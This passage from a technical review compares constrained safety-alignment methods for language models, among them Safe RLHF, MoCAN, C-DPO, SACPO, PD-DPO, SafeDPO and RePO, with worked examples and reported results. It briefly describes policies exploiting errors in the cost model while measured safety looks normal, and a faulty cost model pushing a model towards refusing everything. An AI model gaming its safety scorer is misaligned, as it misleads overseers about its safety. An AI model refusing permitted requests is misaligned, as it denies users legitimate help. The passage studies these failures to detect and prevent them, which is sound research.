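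Their mathematics experiment shows how this can affect a language model. They trained Qwen2.5 models to keep solutions short, with correctness as one of the constraints. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 73% of grade-school problems with combined standardisation, averaging 120 tokens per solution, and 89% with separate standardisation, averaging 257. Combined standardisation had shortened solutions by sacrificing correctness. PPO with a multiplier also reached 89%, with solutions of 328 tokens, so separate standardisation fixes a weakness of GRPO rather than improving constrained training in general.

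### Why the last model may be a bad one

Oscillation can persist even with small steps. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a problem in which one player picks x to maximise xy and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α simultaneously, each reacts to where the other was, and their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Taking turns stops the growth, but the players still circle the solution without reaching it.

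The model and its multiplier behave similarly, except that the KL term damps the motion by pulling the model towards the reference. The damping is weak when β is small. Li and colleagues construct an example with two possible answers in which the standard updates never converge when β = 0.05 and the step sizes are 0.6.

In theory, the standard updates are generally guaranteed to approach the solution only on average over all steps, so individual models can still exceed the limit. In the run with η = 6, exactly 10% of answers are harmful on average over the cycle, which meets the limit, but every second model gives 15% harmful answers, and the developers might stop training at one of those.

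Deploying the average policy itself would require storing every intermediate model and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights is possible, although *Certifiable Safe RLHF* calls it impossible for large models. However, the resulting network isn't the average of the policies, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Damping the multiplier

The plain update reacts only to the size of the violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study a version that also reacts to its change. If g is the current violation E[c] − b and g′ is the previous one, the update becomes

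λ ← max(0, λ + ηg + ω(g − g′)).

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control. In the slow-learning version of the example, ω = 4.2 removes almost all of the overshoot, and λ settles at 1.44. But harm also falls more slowly, with 21% of answers harmful after 13 updates, compared with 11% under the plain rule.

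Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this rule reaches the same solutions as the augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique that adds a quadratic penalty for violations. Increasing ω damps the oscillation until it disappears, but a very large ω makes the problem badly conditioned and slows convergence. Because nobody knows the right value in advance, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing existing schedules for the older method's penalty.

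The proof covers a single gradient step of the model per multiplier update, but PPO commonly takes several gradient steps on each batch. With several steps, the equivalence holds only for the first, and in that case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien advise using the augmented Lagrangian directly. Their own tests use small synthetic problems.

Full PID control adds a third term, with one more setting to tune. *LOCU* tested it with several constraints, and only a narrow range of settings kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

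Another approach penalises large values of λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such methods, both with proofs that the final policy converges. But the penalty shifts the solution. If we subtract 0.05λ from the violation at each update in the three-answer example, λ settles at 1.28 and 13% of answers are harmful.

### The optimistic primal-dual method

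Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the model as well as the multiplier. Each iteration first computes a predicted model and multiplier, using the previous round's predictions. It then returns to the values it started from and makes the actual updates, using the predicted multiplier to update the model and the predicted model's costs to update the multiplier.

The proof shows that the last policy converges, not only the average over iterations. The distance to the solution, measured as a KL divergence plus the squared error in the multipliers, shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The theorem assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded scores, a reference model that gives every answer some minimum probability, and exact policy updates. For a real network, the guarantee is only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error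 in each update and on the minimum probability, which is vanishingly small for an answer of several hundred tokens, so the bound may not be informative for an actual run.

The language-model experiment tests only part of the method that the theory covers. Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with PPO, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF and about 27,000 prompts. They changed only the multiplier's update, replacing the gradient g with 2g − g′ and applying it to log λ. This is the PI rule with ω = η, which damps the multiplier.

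The experiment used large step sizes, 0.5 for the multiplier and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the networks, to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint with a competitive reward, while the standard one ended up less safe. The scores came from the same reward and cost models that had guided training. This is good evidence that damping helps when the step sizes are too large, but it doesn't show that a team with a well-chosen η would benefit.

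### A fixed penalty that switches off

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF for short) avoids oscillation in λ altogether. The objective is

maximise E[r] − ν · max(0, E[c] − b),

plus the usual KL term, with a fixed weight ν. In the three-answer example, an ordinary penalty lands on 10% harm only at a weight of 1.44. With CS-RLHF's penalty, any weight above 1.44 has its optimum there, because going over the limit costs more than it gains and going further below it earns nothing. With a weight of 1, the harmful share would still be 21%.

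The theorem is weaker than the guaranteed feasibility described in the paper. If rewards lie between −R and R and the weight ν is at least R/ε, the optimal policy earns at least as much reward as the constrained solution and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the constrained solution has a non-negative mean reward. Without that assumption, ν must be at least 2R/ε. In the three-answer example, the theorem requires a weight of 100 to guarantee that harm exceeds the limit by no more than one percentage point. The guarantee applies only to the true optimum, which training may not find.

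With a penalty weight of ν = 30, CS-RLHF kept every test answer in the safe region but gave much less helpful answers. In theory, a weight this large shouldn't reduce helpfulness below the constrained optimum, because the penalty is zero within the limit. With weights between 3 and 10, roughly half of the answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) were still unsafe.

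Batch noise is one possible explanation. A policy exactly at the limit exceeds it by chance in many batches and receives the full penalty each time. In the three-answer example with 64 answers per batch, ν = 30 would hold the harm rate near 5%, half the limit. So the weight still needs tuning, though less precisely than the weight of an ordinary penalty.

CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a plain classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Human judges compared all four combinations of the old and new components, which separates the effects of the two changes.

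| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Switching penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Switching penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Switching from the multiplier to the penalty adds 6 points of safety with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. The new cost model has a larger effect than the penalty, adding 11 points under the multiplier and 23 under the penalty. However, the test favours the new cost model because the prompts came from the team's own dataset, which also supplied the classifier's training data. The results support trying the penalty, but they don't show that it beats a carefully damped multiplier.

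### Reading the training curves

A team should plot λ, mean cost and reward together, and periodically have people or an independent model judge a sample of answers. The most common failures look quite different from one another in these plots and judgements.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| λ climbs without end and the cost levels off above the limit | Infeasible threshold, or a cost model that overstates harm | Train briefly on cost alone to find the lowest reachable value; check scores against human labels; then loosen the threshold or correct the scores |
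| λ sits at its cap and the model still breaks the limit | Cap too low, or standardisation that cancels the penalty | Raise the cap; standardise reward and cost separately |
| λ stays at zero and the cost is below the limit | Slack constraint | Nothing, unless the threshold is looser than intended |
| λ stays near zero and the cost is above the limit | Step size or starting value too small, especially when updating log λ | Raise either one |
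| The model swings between refusing and complying with harmful requests | Multiplier too fast for the model, or a delayed cost estimate | Lower η; add a PI term; shorten the moving average |
| The cost falls but independent judges see no gain in safety | The model exploits errors in the cost model | Stop; label recent answers and refit the cost model |

λ climbs early in a healthy run as well as when the threshold is infeasible, but in a healthy run the cost is still falling. In the three-answer example with the impossible limit b = −1.1, the cost flattens just above −1 while λ keeps rising by about 0.05 per update at η = 0.5. By then the reward has almost no influence in any method that divides by 1 + λ, so a long run like this wastes computing time and makes the model less helpful.

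When a limit seems impossible to meet, the cost model is worth checking before the threshold. The CS-RLHF paper reports a test of Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled answers, in which it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was far below the 86% that Dai and colleagues reported, and the gap is unexplained. If a cost model behaved this way in training, a limit that was actually easy to meet could look impossible, and the multiplier would push the language model towards refusing everything.

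The hardest failure to notice is the policy exploiting the cost model, because λ, the measured cost and the reward can all look normal. None of the changes to the multiplier described above helps with this. Damping, for example, only makes the measured cost approach the limit more smoothly.

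## Imposing a safety constraint without a reinforcement learning loop

Even with a well-damped multiplier, Safe RLHF has to run PPO while the multiplier changes, and every update needs fresh answers from the model. Several later methods replace PPO with DPO. Most of them use the earlier formula for the best policy at a given multiplier λ, which reweights the reference model's answers by exp((r − λc)/β). With this formula, a team can estimate how harmful the best policy would be at each λ and so find the right λ before training a language model.

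### Finding the multiplier before training

For one prompt and a given λ, the goal is to maximise the average of

r − λc − β log(π/π₀)

over the policy's answers. Let π_λ be the reweighted policy, π₀ · exp((r − λc)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms of this definition gives r − λc = β log(π_λ/π₀) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the expression above, π₀ cancels, and the average becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

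Only the second term depends on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_λ is the best policy and the maximum is β log Z. Averaging over prompts and adding the threshold's contribution, λb, gives the dual function from earlier, D(λ) = β E[log Z(x; λ)] + λb. Because Z is an average over the reference model's answers, D does not depend on the trained policy.

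Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that this convex function is also smooth and, unless the constraints are redundant, has a single minimum that gradient descent finds quickly. The slope of D at λ is b minus the mean cost of π_λ. The curvature is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

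In the three-answer example, with β = 1 and b = −0.8, the dual function is log[(e^(2−λ) + e^(1+λ) + e^λ)/3] − 0.8λ.

| λ | Probability of harmful answer | Mean cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.309 |
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.58 | 0.653 |
| 1.44 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.93 | 0.650 |

The minimum is at λ ≈ 1.44, the same value found earlier by setting the harm rate to 10%. Starting from λ = 1, Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature at each step, gives 1.34, 1.43 and 1.44. The minimum value, 0.608, equals the constrained policy's mean reward of 0.858 minus its KL divergence of 0.250.

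For a real model nobody can sum over every answer, so the team samples some from the reference model and scores them. For each prompt, it rescales the weights exp((r − λc)/β) to add up to one. The weighted mean of the costs then estimates the mean cost of a model that doesn't exist yet. The same samples serve for any other threshold or any other β. (The formula can even replace training: a developer can sample many answers to each prompt at inference time and pick one at random with these weights.)

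### MoCAN: one multiplier, one training run

Huang and colleagues turn this into a method called MoCAN, for model-based constrained alignment via dualization. It has four steps.

1. Sample answers from the reference model and score each one for reward and cost.
2. Minimise the dual function on these scores to get λ.
3. Take pairs of answers and give each answer the combined score s = r − λc. Label answer 1 as preferred with probability σ(s₁ − s₂), and otherwise label answer 2 as preferred.
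4. Run DPO once on the labelled pairs.

The labels in the third step are random, but their frequencies reflect the differences in score between answers. In the example, at λ = 1.44, the useful answer beats the harmful one in 87% of the labels and the refusal in 73%. DPO recovers the score differences from these percentages, and with enough pairs it learns the policy with 10% harm.

MoCAN requires the trained model's mean cost to be lower than the reference model's by at least a set margin. In the example, a limit of −0.8 is a margin of 0.47, because the reference model's mean cost is −0.33. Adding a constant to every cost for a prompt shifts both means equally, so a margin works even with a cost model that has no meaningful zero. However, a margin constrains only the improvement, so a model that starts out very harmful can meet a large margin and still be harmful.

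Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with about 27,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, predicted the safety margin for eight values of λ, and trained a model at each value. The predicted margins ranged from −1.42 at λ = 0.1, meaning a model slightly more harmful than the starting one, to 5.39 at λ = 2. Six of the eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the margin measured on test prompts. The other two models were slightly safer than predicted.

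The same cost model scored the answers in training and in the test, so the experiment checks the calculation of λ but does not show whether people would find the answers safer. In a partly independent evaluation by GPT-4-turbo, MoCAN was the safest method tested at any given level of helpfulness. The other methods included plain DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF model.

The accuracy of the predictions is a little surprising. At β = 0.1, the value used in these runs, a one-point lead in combined score multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For many prompts the estimate must therefore depend on one or two of the 128 sampled answers, while the exact optimum might favour answers too rare to appear among them. Perhaps DPO doesn't reach those rare answers either, so the prediction and the trained model fall short of the optimum by similar amounts.

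With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, λ came out too high, particularly for strict limits, because the sample contained too few very safe answers. About 600 prompts were enough for λ to settle. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to sample more answers per prompt before adding prompts.

Each training run updated small adapters instead of all the weights and took about 15 hours on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Huang and colleagues claim a saving of at least 25% over methods that update λ during training. But they estimated Safe RLHF's running time at 40 to 60 hours from another project's report, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

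They also prove that inaccurate scores can make the finished policy miss its margin by at most a multiple of ε, where ε is the cost model's typical error on differences between the reference model's answers. The multiple grows with the policy's distance from the reference model, and it grows fastest when training greatly raises the probability of rare answers. So the bound is weakest when training makes common an answer that the cost model scores inaccurately, like the disguised harmful answer described earlier. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy meets the limit under the learned cost model, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out is hard to verify.

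### PECAN: the same calculation from comparisons alone

MoCAN needs a reward model and a cost model. PECAN, the preference-based version, works directly from human comparisons of helpfulness and safety. It first runs DPO separately on each set of comparisons to produce a helpful model and a safe model. It then computes scores from these models using DPO's identity, in which β log(π/π₀) equals the score that the model was trained on, up to a constant for each prompt.

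In the three-answer example, the safety-only model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.06 and each of the other two 0.47. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 2, the difference between a cost of +1 and a cost of −1. The unknown constants cancel because PECAN's constraint is also a margin. PECAN samples answers from the reference model, computes their log-probabilities under all three models, minimises the dual function to get λ, and relabels the original pairs for a final DPO run.

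PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in comparisons judged by GPT-4-turbo. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the log-probabilities, which predicted human preferences less reliably than the dedicated scoring models. They didn't test whether PECAN met its safety constraint, because the method has no cost model to measure it. A team that needs to demonstrate a particular level of safety would still need a separate measure, which removes some of PECAN's appeal.

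### C-DPO: relabel, train, adjust

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, still alternate between updating the model and the multiplier λ, but they update the model with DPO. Their method, C-DPO, computes the reward r and cost c of every answer in the dataset once. In each round, it labels the pairs by r − λc, runs DPO, samples four answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the new model, and adjusts λ according to the answers' mean cost. Finally, it returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

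Huang and colleagues criticise this design for two reasons. First, it trains a whole model just to learn the slope of the dual function, which takes far more computation than estimating the slope from stored samples. Second, the update does not stop λ from becoming negative, which could happen if the limit were easy to meet, and the labels would then favour harmful responses.

A third weakness of C-DPO is how it labels pairs. Its theory calls for random labels like MoCAN's, but to save computation Liu and colleagues always prefer the answer with the higher combined score, which discards the size of the difference. In the three-answer example, the harmful answer ranks first when λ is below 0.5, second when it is between 0.5 and 1, and last when it is above 1. DPO trained to convergence on such labels would give the top-ranked answer a probability of one, so no value of λ would produce a harm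 rate of 10%. The real trade-off is smoother because training is limited and each of the 15,000 pairs switches labels at a different λ. But the λ that C-DPO settles on is still not the multiplier of the original problem.

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, then set the limit on mean cost at zero. Over 15 rounds, λ settled near 0.4. For testing, they scored five answers to each of 2,000 prompts with the same reward and cost models that had guided training.

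| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

At λ = 0.4, the model meets the limit with a much higher reward than the Safe RLHF model. But its mean cost is barely below zero, with a spread of almost 17 points. If the costs followed a bell curve, nearly half of the answers would count as harmful. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, this model described how to do it, whereas the λ = 1 model mostly discussed licences and customs declarations. The constraint worked as specified, but a limit of zero on the mean cost was far too loose for a model that people would call safe.

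The comparison with Safe RLHF is fairer at λ = 1, where the two models have similar costs, and C-DPO still has the higher reward. But the two methods started from different models, and C-DPO's had already been trained on BeaverTails answers, so the gain may come as much from the starting model as from the method.

### SACPO and PD-DPO: one preference after the other

The reweighting formula also splits into two factors, exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β), so a team can train for helpfulness first and then for safety, with the helpful model as the new reference. In the three-answer example, the first stage gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the first answer's probability by e^(−1.44) and the others by e^(1.44), then rescaling, gives the constrained solution of 0.10, 0.66 and 0.24.

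SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained language model policy optimization) uses this relationship. Let π_r be the helpful model, and take a pair in which annotators found answer y⁺ safer than answer y⁻. The loss in the second stage is

−log σ( (β/λ) log[π(y⁺|x)/π_r(y⁺|x)] − (β/λ) log[π(y⁻|x)/π_r(y⁻|x)] ).

This is ordinary DPO on safety comparisons, with π_r as the reference and β/λ in place of β. It needs two training runs and no scoring models. But the team must supply λ, and SACPO doesn't include a method for finding it. The guarantee weakens as the chosen λ moves away from the correct value. A team with scoring models could get λ from the dual function, but then it might as well use MoCAN.

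PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO) starts from annotators' safety comparisons, which reveal differences in cost. It therefore solves the formula for the cost, giving c = (r − β log(π/π₀))/λ plus a constant for each prompt. It then replaces r with β log(π_r/π₀), where π_r is a model already trained for helpfulness with DPO. The original reference model π₀ cancels, so for a fixed λ, PD-DPO trains on the same loss as SACPO, given above.

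PD-DPO adds a rule for updating λ. In each round, annotators repeatedly judge sampled answers as safe or unsafe. The share of "unsafe" votes for an answer estimates σ(c), and inverting σ gives its cost. The method then adjusts λ based on the average cost, up to a cap. After the last round, it picks one of the models from all the rounds at random. The PD-DPO paper proves that the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit both shrink towards zero with more rounds, more votes and broader preference data. However, the bound depends on the number of possible prompt-answer pairs, which is so large for a language model that the guarantee has little practical value.

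Collecting votes in every round is also expensive, and the experiments do not include it. The main version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the constraint becomes a penalty with a hand-set weight. The adaptive version is the short extra stage described earlier. It takes its costs from a released cost model, so the method again depends on a third trained model.

The first stage may contribute little when λ = 3. At that weight, the PD-DPO paper cut the number of helpfulness comparisons from about 27,000 to about 270. The mean reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69, which is a small loss compared with the gaps between models in the C-DPO results, and the mean cost improved from −10.6 to −12.1. The safety comparisons evidently determine most of the outcome at this weight.

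### SafeDPO: no multiplier

SafeDPO trains a single model on pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness, with each answer also labeled safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO marks the safe one as preferred instead. It then runs DPO on the modified data.

In the three-answer example, the harmful answer now loses every comparison, while the useful answer still beats the refusal 73% of the time. DPO lowers its loss by pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero, and the probabilities of the useful answer and the refusal approach 0.73 and 0.27. The swap therefore acts like an infinite multiplier. It makes SafeDPO easy to run, but the team cannot set a target harm rate, such as 10% or 5%, and gets whatever rate remains when training stops. A wrong safety label also does more damage than in the other methods, because it can reverse a preference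 however small the difference in harm.

### The methods side by side

The table largely follows the comparison in the PD-DPO paper and adds CAID, a method that updates λ repeatedly, for reference. The count includes any scoring models a method needs, but a team that downloads them trains only the language model.

| Method | Models trained | Data needed | Is λ learned? | Guarantee for the finished model |
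|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 3 (reward, cost, language) | Scored answers from the reference model | Once, before training | Yes, if the ideal policy meets the limit under the learned cost model |
| PECAN | 3 language models | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | Once, before the final run | As for MoCAN |
| C-DPO | 3, with the language model retrained each round | Scored pairs, plus new answers each round | After every round | None |
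| CAID | 3, with the language model retrained each round | Scored answers, new ones each round | After every round | Yes, up to the network's limitations |
| SACPO | 2 language models | Helpfulness and safety comparisons | No | Yes, if the chosen λ is close to the right one |
| PD-DPO | 2 language models | Both kinds of comparison, plus safety votes to update λ | In theory; fixed in the main experiments | Yes, for a model picked at random from all rounds |
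| SafeDPO | 1 language model | Helpfulness comparisons with safety labels | No λ | None |

PD-DPO trains two models instead of three, which saves the work of training a scoring model. It also uses less memory than PPO, which has to keep the scoring models and value functions available throughout. The PD-DPO paper presents the memory saving as large, but MoCAN and C-DPO can compute their scores in advance and unload the scoring models, so during DPO they need only the model in training and its reference, as PD-DPO does.

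Safe RLHF's main protection against a faulty cost model is collecting fresh human labels on the latest model's answers. Of these methods, only the theoretical version of PD-DPO keeps this protection.

### When the network falls short of the formula

The dual function gives the right multiplier for an ideal policy, but a network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may stop before reaching it. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, training moves the model's log-probabilities only 80% of the way from the reference to the ideal policy. At λ = 1.44, the harm rate is then 13%, and a one-shot method stops there without adjusting λ. Reducing this network's harm rate to 10% would require λ = 1.64.

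CAID, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this objection by repeating the dual update. It trains the model for the current λ, measures how far the trained model is from the limit, adjusts λ and trains again. In the example, it would measure 13% and keep raising λ towards 1.64. C-DPO follows a similar cycle, but Zhang and colleagues also analyse how much the network's limitations can worsen the result.

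This gives the earlier bound on the duality gap, (M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν, where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. If the network can imitate a policy only to within an error of ν, and no score is larger than M, the error can change the Lagrangian's mean reward by up to Mν, its KL term by up to βν, and its weighted constraints by up to M‖λ‖₁ν.

With scores of up to 20, a β of 0.1 and a single multiplier equal to 1, the bound is about 40ν, so ν would have to be below 0.025 to guarantee a gap of less than one point of reward. Nobody measures ν in practice, since that would mean comparing the network's closest imitation with the target for every possible policy. The bound shows what the gap depends on, but a team can't use it to certify a model.

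The best evidence on whether the gap matters is indirect. In the MoCAN experiment, the margins that Huang and colleagues predicted for an ideal policy were close to those of trained 7-billion-parameter models. A single λ computed in advance was therefore accurate enough for the mean cost in that setting, though the trained models may still have sacrificed more helpfulness than necessary. A sensible compromise is to compute λ once, train, measure the cost of the new model's answers, and retrain with an adjusted λ only if that cost clearly misses the limit.

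### Direct comparisons

The PD-DPO paper has the widest comparison under common conditions. It fine-tunes the Alpaca-7B reproduction on PKU-SafeRLHF and compares PD-DPO with PECAN, SACPO, SafeDPO, the third-round Safe RLHF model and P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO without a guarantee. The evaluation used GPT-4 and the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models.

On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the Safe RLHF model ranked first. PD-DPO with a fixed λ was roughly level with P-SACPO and ahead of SACPO, PECAN and SafeDPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scoring models ranked PD-DPO first. Since PD-DPO with a fixed λ uses the same loss function as SACPO, its lead over SACPO probably comes from training settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of λ. SafeDPO may have been at a disadvantage because the reproduction omitted an extra round of supervised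 fine-tuning from the original method.

Safe RLHF ranked first, but its model went through three rounds of training with new human labels and red-team prompts that the other models didn't have, so the ranking doesn't prove that PPO is better than DPO. Safe RLHF also needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, while PD-DPO with a fixed λ ran on one 96-gigabyte GPU.

Another problem is that GPT-4 tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to models it rated as safer, perhaps because the test prompts were all safety-sensitive. This makes it hard to tell from its ratings whether a model has become safer by being less useful.

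The results for the adaptive version of PD-DPO conflict. According to the paper's text, the adaptive stage significantly improved on fixed λ = 2 and put the model well ahead of P-SACPO. But in the paper's table for different thresholds, the adaptive model has a mean cost of 3.0 and a mean reward of −10.0 at the recommended threshold of 1.495. In the table for fixed λ = 3, the mean cost is −10.6 and the mean reward is 0.1, both far better. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the case for the adaptive stage is weak until someone repeats the experiment.

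This comparison did not include MoCAN, C-DPO or CAID, the methods that learn λ from explicit reward and cost scores. A team that already has such scores would most want to see these three tested against one another.

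## Making the constraint hold for every prompt

Most of the methods so far limit the mean cost, which a model can satisfy even if it always answers one prompt harmfully. Suppose a model receives ten prompts equally often. On nine it always answers safely, at a cost of −1, and on the tenth it always answers harmfully, at a cost of +1. The mean cost is −0.8, which meets the limit used in the earlier examples. A model with a 10% chance of a harmful answer on every prompt has the same mean cost, so a constraint on the mean doesn't distinguish between the two models.

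Training under an average constraint can also push a model towards the first pattern, because the harmful answers that remain are on the prompts where they earn the most reward. For example, a set of ten prompts could contain nine copies of the earlier three-answer prompt and one hard prompt on which the harmful answer has a reward of 5 instead of 2.

| Limit | λ, ordinary prompts | Harmful, ordinary prompts | λ, hard prompt | Harmful, hard prompt |
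|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost over all ten at most −0.8 | 1.79 | 5% | 1.79 | 53% |
| Mean cost over all ten at most −0.97 | 2.94 | 0.5% | 2.94 | 10% |
| Mean cost of each prompt at most −0.8 | 1.44 | 10% | 2.94 | 10% |

With one multiplier for all ten prompts, more than half of the answers to the hard prompt are harmful. Tightening the average limit to −0.97 brings that down to 10%, but the ordinary prompts then get twice the penalty they need. A separate limit for each prompt avoids this but requires a separate multiplier for each.

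Even a limit on each prompt's mean allows some harmful answers, so the strictest version would limit the cost of every single answer.

### Penalising each answer's own violation

When a constraint limits only the mean cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In the paper's example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

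Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(0, c) before averaging. The −10 becomes 0, the 5 stays as it is, and the mean is now 2.5. A safe answer counts as zero however safe it is, so it can't offset a harmful one. The objective is

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · E[max(0, c)].

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* looks similar, but it applies the maximum after averaging. In this example that penalty would be zero.

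After each batch, RePO increases λ in proportion to the batch's mean of max(0, c), up to a cap. Because max(0, c) is never negative, λ never falls, and no policy can make E[max(0, c)] strictly less than 0. The constraint E[max(0, c)] ≤ 0 is therefore never strictly feasible, and a finite Lagrange multiplier may not exist. For this reason, Peng and colleagues describe λ as a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

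RePO still applies one weight, λ, to all prompts. In the ten-prompt example, λ = 5 leaves 1.3% harmful answers on the ordinary prompts and 21% on the hard one. Raising λ to 10 reduces the hard prompt's rate to 0.2%. RePO can therefore reduce harmful answers on hard prompts, but only by raising the penalty on unsafe answers to every prompt.

PPO works with advantages, and an answer with a lower cost than expected can still be unsafe. RePO therefore uses the cost model to split each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on reward alone for the safe ones and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for the unsafe ones. The reward keeps its full weight on safe answers however large λ becomes, whereas Safe RLHF reduces that weight for every answer as λ grows.

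Peng and colleagues first started from a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under an average constraint did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two models.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
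|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

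The most informative comparison is between RePO and Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. Their mean costs are close, but 4% of RePO's answers are unsafe, compared with 9% of Safe RLHF's. This is what we would expect if RePO stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO also has a much lower mean cost, so a stricter limit on average cost might have achieved part of the gain.

The same cost model guided the training and scored these answers. GPT-4, which was given partly different prompts, also rated RePO the safest but classified 28% of its Alpaca-7B answers as unsafe.

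### A limit for each kind of harm

A less ambitious option is to set a limit for each category of harm. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) give each category its own safety margin within DPO. The margin is how far the safe answer must score above the unsafe one during training. It widens while the model gives unsafe answers in that category and narrows once the model has improved. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness than six other preference-learning methods on two models, with a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories.

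The approach needs data labelled by type of harm, such as Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has 19 categories, and enough prompts in each category. With 50 prompts and a true harm rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a margin that closely tracks the measured rate will partly track noise.

Category limits help when failures cluster by category. In the opening example, one prompt in ten always fails. If these prompts all belong to a single category, that category exceeds its limit. If they are spread evenly over the categories, each category has a mean cost of −0.8 and meets its limit.

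### Limiting the worst few per cent

Risk measures don't need categories. The 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a cost is its mean over the worst 5% of cases. It equals

min over t of { t + E[max(0, c − t)] / 0.05 },

and the best t is the cost at which the worst 5% begins. This form is convenient for training because it needs no sorting. RePO's penalty is the same expectation with t fixed at zero. At a level of 0% instead of 95%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the level approaches 100% it approaches the worst case.

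CVaR depends on whether each case is a prompt or a sampled answer. If it is computed over the mean cost of each prompt, the 95% CVaR is +1 for the ten prompts in the opening example and −0.8 for the model with a 10% risk on every prompt. If it is computed over sampled answers, both models have the same CVaR, +1. CVaR is also noisy, since the worst 5% of a batch of 64 answers is about three answers.

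Work on training language models under such limits is at an early stage. Zizhan Zheng, one of C-DPO's developers, leads a Tulane University project called *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding*. The team plans to develop a version of RLHF with a CVaR constraint. They aim to produce policies with different degrees of caution, then combine a few of them at inference time to suit the user. The project lists a paper on risk-conditioned fine-tuning as under review in May 2026.

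### One multiplier per training example

Hounie and colleagues go furthest in giving every training prompt its own limit. Their safety problem is

minimise E[KL(π ‖ π₀)] over safe prompts,

subject to π(refusal | x) ≥ ε₁ for every unsafe prompt x,

and π(refusal | x) ≤ ε₂ for every safe prompt x.

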